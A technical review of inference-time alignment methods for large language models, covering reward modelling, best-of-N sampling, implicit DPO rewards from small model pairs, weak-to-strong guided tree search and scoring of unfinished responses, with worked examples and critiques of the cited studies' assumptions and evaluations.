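# Steering large language models toward user preferences at inference time with small models and tree search

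## Aligning a model by training it or by steering its output

Inference-time alignment steers a large language model's output toward people's preferences while the model is writing, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how the model continues a given text. Training-time alignment, the more common approach, changes the weights so that the model's ordinary output fits preferences better. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) divides alignment methods into these two kinds and notes that one practical advantage of steering is that it remains possible when the weights are frozen or inaccessible, as they are for a customer who rents a model over the internet.

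Many of the founding results on steering date from 2023 and 2024, and they rely on two ideas. The first is to have a smaller model, the guide, score or propose text for a large one, the strong model, whose weights stay frozen. The second is to search by keeping several unfinished responses at once, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. Many methods do both. Their target comes from the theory of training, so training has to be explained first.

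### From comparisons to a reward

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Because the program draws at random, the same prompt can yield different responses. Another procedure can intervene after any token, because the program runs the model separately for each one.

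Preferences enter through comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people can often judge which of two responses is better more easily than they can write an expert response themselves. The standard way to turn such judgments into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

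P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A response whose reward is higher by 1 gets 73% of the votes, and one whose reward is higher by 2 gets 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these shares, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

A reward model is a network fitted to this formula, usually a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each training pair contributes a loss of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Because people compared finished responses, the reward model learns to score finished responses, which causes a good deal of trouble when a search has to score unfinished ones.

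### The target that training and steering share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on the reward model without moving far from where it started. Write p₀ for the starting model and p for the model in training. The objective is to maximise

average reward of responses drawn from p − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over responses y drawn from p. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and β sets the penalty per nat.

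Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing divergence from the starting model. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds that a small divergence suggests the starting model's other abilities have largely survived.

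This objective has an exact solution, the distribution

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one for the given prompt. In words: take the starting model's distribution and reweight every response by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Suppose a model gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β = 1 the reweighted probabilities are about 55% and 45%. Halve β, so that movement is cheaper, and B rises to 86%. A response that p₀ would never write stays at zero whatever its reward.

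The proof starts by moving the penalty inside the average, which makes the objective the average of r − β log p + β log p₀. By the definition of q, r + β log p₀ equals β log q + β log Z, so the objective is β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q). Since Z does not depend on p, the best available p is the one closest to q. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) works through the same steps. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

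The ideal distribution q is known, but nobody can sample from it directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. Training approximates q in the model's weights. Reinforcement learning moves p toward q over many rounds of sampling and scoring, after which ordinary token-by-token sampling from p roughly matches sampling from q, with no extra computation per response. Inference-time methods leave p₀ unchanged and approximate q afresh for each prompt. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small auxiliary model to propose text and a reward model to weigh it, and proves that this procedure approximates the reweighted distribution. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the two families "learning-based" and "search-based" algorithms for the same optimisation problem.

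That symmetry is only approximate. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) observes that current techniques often frame alignment as a search for the output with the highest reward, and a search that only maximises reward has no β. It stays near the starting model because it can only choose among texts that model proposed, so the number of proposals controls how far it can move away, as β does in training.

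Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, trains the model toward the same target without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula for q to isolate the reward gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels Z, because both responses answer the same prompt and only the difference in their rewards matters. The resulting loss involves only the model in training, p, and its starting point, p₀: −log σ(β log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − β log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))). Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Any DPO-trained model, compared with its starting point, also defines a reward, called the implicit reward, which steering methods later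 use as a guide.

### Best-of-N

The simplest inference-time method is best-of-N, which draws N complete responses from the model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. It is a strong baseline. Beirami and colleagues list several studies in which it traded off win rate against KL divergence at least as well as reinforcement learning did. Meta's developers also used it in training, fine-tuning Llama 2 on the highest-scoring responses.

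How far does best-of-N move the output from the starting model? Rank all responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a random draw lands anywhere with equal probability. The highest of N draws then has density N·u^(N−1) at rank u, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, and at N = 1,000 it is 5.9. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used N = 60,000, where it is 10. Each doubling of N doubles the work but adds less than 0.7 nats.

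Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression, which papers had quoted for some years as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation implicitly assumes that no response is sampled twice, which is nearly true for long, open-ended answers but false for short ones. With Gemma 9B and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose around N = 20. Curves plotted with the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-N moves from the original model, which makes competing methods look better by comparison.

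Quality has a matching bound. If we draw N + 1 responses and give N to best-of-N and one to the plain model, the top response is equally likely to be any of them, so best-of-N wins at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% at N = 16. This calculation uses the same reward model to select the response and to determine the winner, and people may well disagree with its rankings.

Best-of-N improves responses with little KL divergence from the plain model, but it uses computation inefficiently. Beirami and colleagues compare it with rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses one after another and stops at the first whose reward clears a threshold. By their formulas, at the same divergence as best-of-16, 1.84 nats, rewind-and-repeat wins 92% of comparisons against the plain model. This is slightly less than best-of-16, but it needs only about six draws on average. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement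 learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve a comparable effect. They took this as a reason not to use divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise, a caution that applies when a paper plots two methods against the same KL axis.

The larger waste is that best-of-N finishes every candidate before scoring any. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "Were unicorns easily caught in medieval times?" One candidate goes wrong within its first dozen words by agreeing that they were, but best-of-N still generates the rest of it. Computation grows in proportion to N. In the paper's best-of-N baseline, which uses 128 candidates of up to 384 tokens each, the model may generate about 49,000 tokens to return a 384-token response. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) calls the resulting delay and memory use prohibitive as N rises.

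Selection is also limited to the responses the model writes. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) show in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that if each draw is good with probability γ, then (1/γ)·log(1/ε) draws are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε. For 95% confidence, 60 draws suffice when one response in twenty is good, and about 3,000 when one in a thousand is. The reward model still has to identify the good response.

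Zhou and colleagues treat best-of-N as the limiting case of a search, in which a single step produces the whole response. With shorter steps of several tokens each, the search can score the unfinished responses after every step and discard the bad unicorn answer after its first sentence. This requires a score that is meaningful for unfinished responses.

### What "weak-to-strong" means

In the literature on steering, "weak-to-strong" describes a guide that is smaller or less capable than the model it guides. For example, Zhou and colleagues use 7-billion-parameter models to steer 70-billion-parameter ones. Researchers hope that a small model can carry enough information about what people like, while the large model supplies knowledge and fluent prose.

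The phrase "weak-to-strong" comes from a different experiment. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied how humans might one day supervise models more capable than themselves, using a weak model as a stand-in for the humans. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained the strong model on correct answers to set a ceiling. They then measured how much of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling the strong model recovered when trained on the weak labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model trained on weak labels reaches 70%, it has recovered half the gap.

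On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term that rewarded the strong model for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Results were worst for predicting which chatbot response people prefer, where the strong model usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept that do not work consistently across settings.

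In that experiment, the weak model only produces the labels, and training on them changes the strong model's weights. Steering leaves those weights unchanged, so the guide is needed for every response, and without it the strong model writes exactly as before. Zhou and colleagues present their search as an instance of weak-to-strong generalization, which is fair in the loose sense that a weak source improves a strong model. But the recovered-gap figures measure how a network generalises from faulty labels, so they do not apply to a frozen one. The poor result on preferences is still some reason for caution, since a weak guide has to judge preferences. Hanneke and colleagues use the phrase in another sense, in which the weak model is the strong model's own unaided output and good selection improves it.

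### How experiments grade the output

Human raters are expensive, so most experiments replace them with a model, in one of two ways.

A gold reward model is a reward model that an experiment treats as the truth. Gao and colleagues set the pattern for such experiments in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised against the small models and graded the results with the large one. Because the true score is always available, an experimenter can watch for overoptimization, the point past which the score being optimised keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the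 same design with newer models: a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It also tests noisy labels, drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, because real people are not consistent.

The design is clean but narrow, showing only whether a small model can learn and apply the preferences of one particular large model. If the gold model has a blind spot, that blind spot counts as a correct preference in the results.

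A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually a strong language model, prefers one system's response to another's. The second version of AlpacaEval, the most common benchmark in the steering papers of 2024, has 805 prompts. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the benchmark's developers checked the automatic judge against 20,000 human annotations, and that a system could raise its win rate by writing longer responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for length statistically. The correction raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is sensible, but the comparison covers 38 models and the improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so its benefit is less certain than the two correlations suggest.

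Small samples are a further problem. Qiu and colleagues use GPT-4 to judge responses to 100 prompts per dataset, shuffle the order in which it sees the two responses, and average three runs. A win rate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a single result of 60% is only two standard errors from a tie. Averaging three runs reduces that error somewhat. Win rates also depend on the opponent. Qiu and colleagues report wins over best-of-N, whereas Zhou and colleagues report wins over gpt-4-turbo, which is also their judge, so the two papers' percentages cannot be compared.

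## Turning two small models into a score for preferred text

To choose among unfinished responses, a search must score each one, but an ordinary reward model is trained only on finished responses. Two versions of one small model, from before and after preference training, can provide the score without further training. The score is the difference between the log-probabilities they assign to the same text.

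### Solving for the reward

DPO rests on an equation that expresses the reward through the starting model p₀ and the ideal distribution q:

r(y) = β · log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β · log Z

Steering uses the same equation in reverse. Given a tuned model and the version it started from, the equation gives the reward that the tuning optimised. Z is the same for every response to a prompt and β scales every score equally, so neither affects how those responses rank. Dropping both leaves the implicit reward, log q(y) − log p₀(y).

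A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too. Each token contributes

log( q(token | text so far) / p₀(token | text so far) )

Suppose the tuned model gives the first token of a response a probability of 0.30 and the untuned model gives it 0.10. That token scores log(0.30/0.10) = +1.10. If the tuned model gives the second token 0.20 and the untuned model gives it 0.40, that token scores −0.69, and the running score is 0.41. The tuned model's two probabilities multiply to 0.06 and the untuned model's to 0.04, and log(0.06/0.04) is also 0.41.

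The score measures how much tuning changed a text's probability, not how likely the text is. A token with a probability of 0.95 under both models adds nothing, while a token that tuning raised from 0.001 to 0.02 adds 3.0, even though neither model would often write it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the average score on text drawn from the untuned model is minus a KL divergence and so can't be positive. This means that zero isn't a neutral score and that unremarkable text tends to lose points as it gets longer. Comparisons are therefore safest between texts of similar length that answer the same prompt.

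Preference data doesn't label individual tokens, but token scores can still locate errors. Rafailov and colleagues tested this using a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters and a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary in the summary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The token scores identified both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The paper presents this result as qualitative, and it rests on a few examples.

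### Why an unfinished response already has a score

Partway through a response, this running total provably equals a value function, which estimates how good the finished response will be. Rafailov and colleagues derived the token-level theory. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a pair of small models to guide a tree search, sets out the steps in an appendix.

Let s be the prompt plus the text so far and a the next token. The reward arrives only when the response ends. Write V(s) for the value of the text so far and Q(s, a) for the value of adding token a to it. If a ends the response, Q(s, a) is the reward r(y). Otherwise it is V(s + a), the value of the longer text. The soft Bellman equation, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, ties these values together:

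V(s) = β · log Σₐ p₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

This is a "soft" maximum. With β near zero, V(s) approaches the value of the best available token, and with a very large β it approaches the plain average under p₀. The optimally tuned model then chooses its next token with probability

q(a | s) = p₀(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Taking logarithms gives β · log(q(a | s)/p₀(a | s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For any token that doesn't end the response, the right-hand side is V(s + a) − V(s), so a token's score is the change in value that it causes. Adding up the scores makes all the intermediate values cancel:

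β · (running score of unfinished text) = V(text so far) − V(prompt)

β · (score of a finished response) = r(y) − V(prompt)

V(prompt) equals β log Z, so the second line is the reward equation again. Ding and colleagues set V(prompt) to zero, which does not change the ranking of candidates that answer the same prompt.

A small example illustrates the identity. Let β be 1, and suppose the untuned model starts its answer with word A or word B, each half the time. After A, half of the completions have a reward of 2 and half have a reward of 0. After B, every completion has a reward of 1.2. The value of A is log(½e² + ½) = 1.43, the value of B is 1.2, and the same formula gives the prompt a value of 1.32. The optimally tuned model starts with A 56% of the time, so A's score is log(0.56/0.50) = 0.11, which equals A's value minus the prompt's value (1.43 − 1.32). B's score is −0.12. A search can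 compute these scores from the two models' probabilities without completing a response, whereas other methods train a separate model to estimate them.

### Separating the pair from the model it steers

In the derivation, p₀ is both the model that tuning starts from and the model whose output should improve. Zhou and colleagues observe that different models can fill these two roles. A small model and its tuned version can together compute the implicit reward for any text, including text from another model. A search can therefore use this small pair to score text proposed by a large frozen model. If the large model and the pair divide text into different tokens, a program converts the large model's output to ordinary text and splits it again for the pair.

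Put into the reweighting formula, with S for the strong model and t and u for the tuned and untuned small ones, the target becomes

S(y) · (t(y)/u(y))^c / Z

where c sets how hard the guide pulls. The strong model's own probabilities keep the response fluent and informed, and the ratio t/u tilts them toward what people preferred.

Suitable pairs are easy to find because developers often publish a model both before and after tuning. Ding and colleagues, for example, use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the untuned Llama-3.2-1B. Instruction tuning usually teaches a model more than preferences, such as how to answer a request, and the ratio reflects all of that training. When the strong model already follows instructions, part of the score rewards it for something it would do anyway.

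### Does the small pair rank responses as a tuned strong model would?

The algebra permits borrowing a reward from a small pair but doesn't show that the reward is a good one. Ding and colleagues try to close this gap with an assumption about the models' probabilities. Let U be the untuned strong model and T the ideally tuned version of it, which nobody trains. They assume that for every complete response y

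t(y) = A · T(y)^α and u(y) = B · U(y)^α

where A and B are constants and the positive exponent α is the same in both equations. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

log(t(y)/u(y)) = α · log(T(y)/U(y)) + log(A/B)

If this holds, the small models' score is the strong model's true reward, rescaled and shifted. Both rank all responses in the same order, so the response with the highest score also has the highest true reward.

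The assumption is extremely restrictive. With α = ½, whenever the strong model makes one response 100 times as probable as another, the small model must make it 10 times as probable, for every pair of responses. Raising u to the power 1/α and rescaling it would then reproduce the strong model's probabilities exactly. The small model would have all of the strong model's knowledge and differ only in how sharply it concentrates its probability. The assumption fails if the small model gives a false date a higher probability than the true one and the strong model does the reverse.

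A weaker assumption could support the same conclusion. Even if the untuned models disagree about many facts, the equation for the log-ratios still holds if tuning multiplies each response's probability by related factors in both, because any mistakes t and u share cancel in the division. It is more believable that preference training should shift small and large models in similar directions, but this is an empirical claim, and the appendix doesn't establish it.

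This argument also doesn't fully justify the search, because the assumption covers complete responses, and a power law for these doesn't carry over to unfinished ones. For example, the strong model might have two possible responses that start with opening A, each with a probability of 25%, and one that starts with opening B, with a probability of 50%, so it gives each opening a probability of 50%. With α = ½, the small model weights each response by the square root of its probability under the strong model. A's two responses get a weight of 0.5 each and B's gets 0.71, so the small model gives A a probability of 1/1.71, or 59%.

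Ding and colleagues accept that real models won't fit perfectly, so they add an error term to the equation and argue that the ranking still holds if the error is small or stable across candidates. But any score can be written as α times the true reward plus some error, so the equation has no content without a bound on the error, which the derivation doesn't give. Two responses keep their correct order only if the difference in their errors is smaller than α times the difference in their rewards. Search also picks the candidates with the highest scores, which favours those with large positive errors.

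### What the value identity does and doesn't guarantee

Even if the small pair captures the right preferences, the identity for unfinished text is exact for people's true reward only when the tuned model is the optimum q for that reward, which no real training run reaches. An imperfectly tuned pair still yields an exact value function, but for the reward defined by its own log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that every language model is optimal for some reward, though they warn that the reward may not be smooth or well behaved. The running score is therefore always consistent with the pair's score for finished responses, but both can be wrong.

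The second limit is that V assumes the optimally tuned small model will finish the response. V is the average reward that model would earn from that point, minus its KL penalty. In the example above, the tuned model earns a reward of 2 in 88% of its completions of opening A, so its average reward is 1.76. Subtracting the penalty of 0.33 gives a value of 1.43. Suppose a frozen strong model takes over instead and finishes A well only half the time, as the untuned small model does. Its average reward is then 1.0 after A and 1.2 after B. The running score still favours A, although B is the better choice for a single continuation by the strong model.

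Zhou and colleagues briefly acknowledge that the searched policy can't necessarily achieve the value. Further search narrows the gap. If the strong model samples two completions after A and the search keeps the better one, the average reward is 1.5, and A is the right choice again. The value can also be too low, when the strong model would complete an opening well but the small one would complete it badly. This may well be common when the guide is much weaker than the model it steers.

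### How accurately implicit rewards rank new responses

Theory leaves so much open that the accuracy of real implicit rewards has to be measured in experiments. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained two scorers from the same language model, using the same preference comparisons and the same loss. One was an implicit reward, and the other was an explicit reward model, which computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. They did this for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of a typical guide, and counted how often each scorer ranked the preferred response in a pair first, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

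| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Chat responses reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
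| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse on ordinary chat and even worse when the wording changed. But after training on chat, they did better on mathematics and code, so they do not always generalise badly. Razin and colleagues leave this result for others to explain.

Implicit rewards handle new wording poorly because they can rise only if the probability of particular tokens rises, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. Training that makes "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer can make "Certainly" less likely, even though it means the same thing. An explicit reward model scores text using representations that tend to be similar for sentences with similar meanings, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of the other.

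Razin and colleagues isolated the effect with a small experiment. They wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, then trained both kinds of scorer to prefer agreement. Both were perfect on those eight responses. On paraphrases, the explicit reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Training on eight responses is an extreme case, and the 60% in the table is closer to what a guide would face in practice. But this kind of error matters most for steering, because a strong model's phrasing will often differ from anything in the small pair's training data.

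In the same paper, Razin and colleagues found that a small model's implicit reward can separate good responses from bad ones even when the model can't write a good one itself. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. A 1-billion-parameter model couldn't generate a single valid cycle, but its implicit reward separated valid from invalid cycles in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit reward model's 98.0%. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of two probabilities, which can be large even when both are tiny.

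Other work has also found implicit rewards less accurate than standard reward models on familiar data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) starts from a standard reward model and moves toward DPO in two steps, keeping the same underlying network. Building the score from token probabilities lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons, and subtracting the untuned model's log-probability lowered it further. Razin and colleagues also tried leaving out the untuned model and found that its use didn't explain the gap they had measured, so most of the loss probably comes from scoring with token probabilities.

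*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) comes closer to the weak-to-strong situation, because 8-billion-parameter scorers judge text from much stronger models. Seven frontier models wrote four responses to each task in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual, and a tailored prompt made one of them the right choice. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.7% for an explicit reward model from the same family and 70.0% for the best of the 24 scorers. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the test concerns style more than quality, so an implicit reward could do better on ordinary preferences. Still, 55.4% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that a model pair tuned on general preferences is poor at identifying the response a particular prompt calls for.

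Razin and colleagues scored only complete responses, as did Zhou and Li. Their accuracies therefore don't measure how well a running score ranks the unfinished text that a search depends on.

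## Other ways to score an unfinished response

The obvious alternative to a pair of small models is the reward model itself, which can output a score for a partial response as well as a complete one. Researchers disagree about whether its scores for partial responses are meaningful, and several have trained scorers specifically for unfinished text.

### Why a reward model can misjudge a fragment

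A reward model's training loss compares only finished responses with each other. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can minimise this loss while giving unfinished responses any scores. The paper's example is a reward model that scores every finished response correctly and every unfinished one zero. This model would give a search no guidance until the last token, when almost all of the response has already been chosen.

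The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network won't score fragments at random. It will probably treat a fragment much like a short response that ends at the same place. Qiu and colleagues recomputed an 8-billion-parameter reward model's score after each sentence of an answer about statistical variance. A sentence that introduced a formula and ended in a colon lowered the score by 6.1. The formula added 0.6, and the start of the explanation of its symbols added 4.1. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to an abrupt introduction. A simpler explanation is that an answer that stops at a colon is a bad answer, even if the sentence is a sensible step toward a good one. This can't fully explain the scores, though, because in their other example, an answer about Python, the bare line "Example:" raised the score by 3.1.

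### Two tests with opposite conclusions

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether fragment scores predict final scores. They sampled responses of up to 192 tokens to a single prompt from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for chat models, and scored each response both whole and as a fragment. One fragment ended at exactly a third of the response's length, and the other ended with the last semantically complete segment before that point. They describe the correlation with the final score as very weak in both cases, though slightly higher for the complete segments.

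The second cut depends on the opposite premise. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary reward model is reliable on fragments as long as they are semantically complete. Its method, CARDS, finds the boundaries by measuring the strong model's uncertainty about the next token, using the entropy of its next-token distribution. Models tend to be confident in the middle of a phrase and uncertain at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends a segment just before any token whose entropy reaches a threshold. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model the threshold is 3.0, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. CARDS samples one segment, scores the response so far, and either keeps the segment or draws another.

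Li and colleagues tested the premise on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies. An ordinary reward model scoring segments cut this way separated preferred from rejected responses almost as accurately as it did on full responses, and more accurately than an implicit reward did. The segments' scores also correlated strongly with the scores of the full responses.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues limited responses to 128 tokens and found that the correlation strengthens as a fragment approaches full length. Qiu and colleagues looked only at the first third of longer responses. Both groups used the same 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on HH-RLHF, but only Li and colleagues tested it on material like its training data.

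The choice of prompts may matter most. A search only compares candidates that answer the same prompt, but the correlation between fragment scores and full-response scores across a whole dataset can be high simply because both are higher on some prompts than on others. Testing a single prompt removes that effect but provides very little evidence.

Li and colleagues also tried ending segments at full stops instead of at points of high entropy. With Mistral-7B as the strong model, this raised GPT-4's average rating from 7.66 to 7.80 out of 10, but the strong model had to run about 55% more often. Ending segments at points of high entropy therefore seems to reduce the computation CARDS needs, while the scores seem at least as useful when segments end at full stops.

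In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues kept their tree search fixed and changed only the scorer. With an ordinary reward model scoring the fragments, the search won 51% to 52% of comparisons with best-of-128 at maximum lengths of 192 and 384 tokens, which is about even. With a weighted implicit reward, it won 62% to 64%. The search cuts responses after a fixed number of tokens, often mid-sentence, where Li and colleagues would also expect a reward model to fail. Each group also compared the two complete methods and found that its own performed better.

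### Applying a reward model to every candidate token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, ignore the problem of fragments and use an ordinary reward model at every token. At each step, their method takes the k tokens that the strong model considers most likely, appends each to the text so far, and scores the results:

score(token) = log-probability under the strong model + w · r(prompt + text so far + token)

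The program then picks the token with the highest score or samples a token with probability proportional to its exponentiated score. The weight w sets how strongly the reward counts. The reward model needs no special training, but it must run k times per token.

On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 rated the ARGS response at least as good as the strong model's greedy output 64% of the time, and at least as good as random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens 54% of the time. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point and then lowered it, even though the same reward model was used for both steering and grading. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term reward over the quality of the whole response. Errors in scoring fragments would have this effect, because the highest-scoring fragment need not be the start of the best response.

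Scoring unfinished responses takes a lot of computation when the reward model is as large as the strong model. Li and colleagues calculate that a 128-token response with k = 40 takes 128 runs of the strong model and 5,120 of the reward model, while best-of-20 takes 2,560 runs of the strong model and 20 of the reward model. Generating 100 responses took nearly four hours with either method. Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 with a 2.7-billion-parameter model and found that generation took only 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding.

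A smaller reward model takes less compute but may not be good enough. When Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 gave ARGS an average rating of 3.49, below the 5.26 that the unsteered model scored in their main experiment. CARDS, which calls the reward model only at segment boundaries, scored 5.48 with the same small reward model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* still uses ARGS as a baseline, with k = 25.

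### Training a model to predict the final reward

Controlled Decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the reward model with a value function trained on fragments. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, the strong model first writes many complete responses and an ordinary reward model scores them. The value function then learns to predict the final score from the text up to any point. The training loss is the squared difference

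(V(prompt + first t tokens) − r(full response))²

averaged over every position t. The input is a prompt and a fragment, and the output is one number. As with ARGS, comparing k candidate tokens takes k evaluations.

A squared loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome. In the earlier example, the small pair scored opening A higher, although the strong model did better on average after B. The value function would learn the strong model's averages, 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, and so score B higher. However, Rashid and colleagues point out that each new strong model needs a new set of responses and a newly trained value function.

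The training signal is also noisy. A long fragment usually appears in only one training response, so the model can't learn from an average over several, and every position in that response has the same target. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that value models trained this way give nearly the same score to every token beyond the first few positions. Its alternative loss requires only that the average prediction over a response match the response's reward, so predictions can differ between positions. Many different sets of token values have the right average, so this loss alone doesn't determine the value of each token. Hu and colleagues report that their model still gave lower values to passages they had deliberately damaged.

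They compared both versions with ARGS on 100 general instructions from AlpacaEval. With Qwen3-1.7B as the strong model, unsteered responses averaged 1.8 under a separate reward model. ARGS lowered this average to −9.6, the ordinary value model raised it to 3.1, and the one trained with the alternative loss raised it to 5.5. On harmful requests, where the score rewards safe answers, ARGS raised the average from −6.5 to −3.5, while the two value models raised it to 13.0 and 16.3.

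The comparison favours the value models because they learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS used a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The value models were also as large as the model they steered, so the results don't show that smaller ones would do as well. Hu and colleagues trained them on existing datasets rather than on responses sampled from the steered model, so their values partly describe how other writers would finish a response.

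### Training a reward model on fragments

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train the reward model on the kind of text it will have to score. They take an ordinary preference pair, cut both responses after i tokens, and assume that the beginning of the preferred response is preferred too. The loss for each length i is

−log σ(r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected))

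This requires no new human judgments. It does mislabel some fragments, since a response that goes wrong only in its last paragraph has a good beginning. Rashid and colleagues prove that these errors do no harm with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Under those conditions, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that a response starting with the first beats a response starting with the second. That probability applies to responses like those in the preference data, which may differ from what the strong model would write.

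They use this reward model as ARGS does, but sample the next token instead of always taking the best one. The resulting distribution still differs from the one RLHF would produce. It is proportional to a ratio of two RLHF-optimal distributions, one for fragments of i tokens and one for fragments of i − 1. Computing the exact token probabilities of a single RLHF-optimal model would require a sum over every possible completion.

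Rashid and colleagues graded 100 responses per task with a separate reward model trained on full responses:

| Method | Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | Dialogue, Llama-2-7B | General chat, Zephyr-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward model trained on fragments | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
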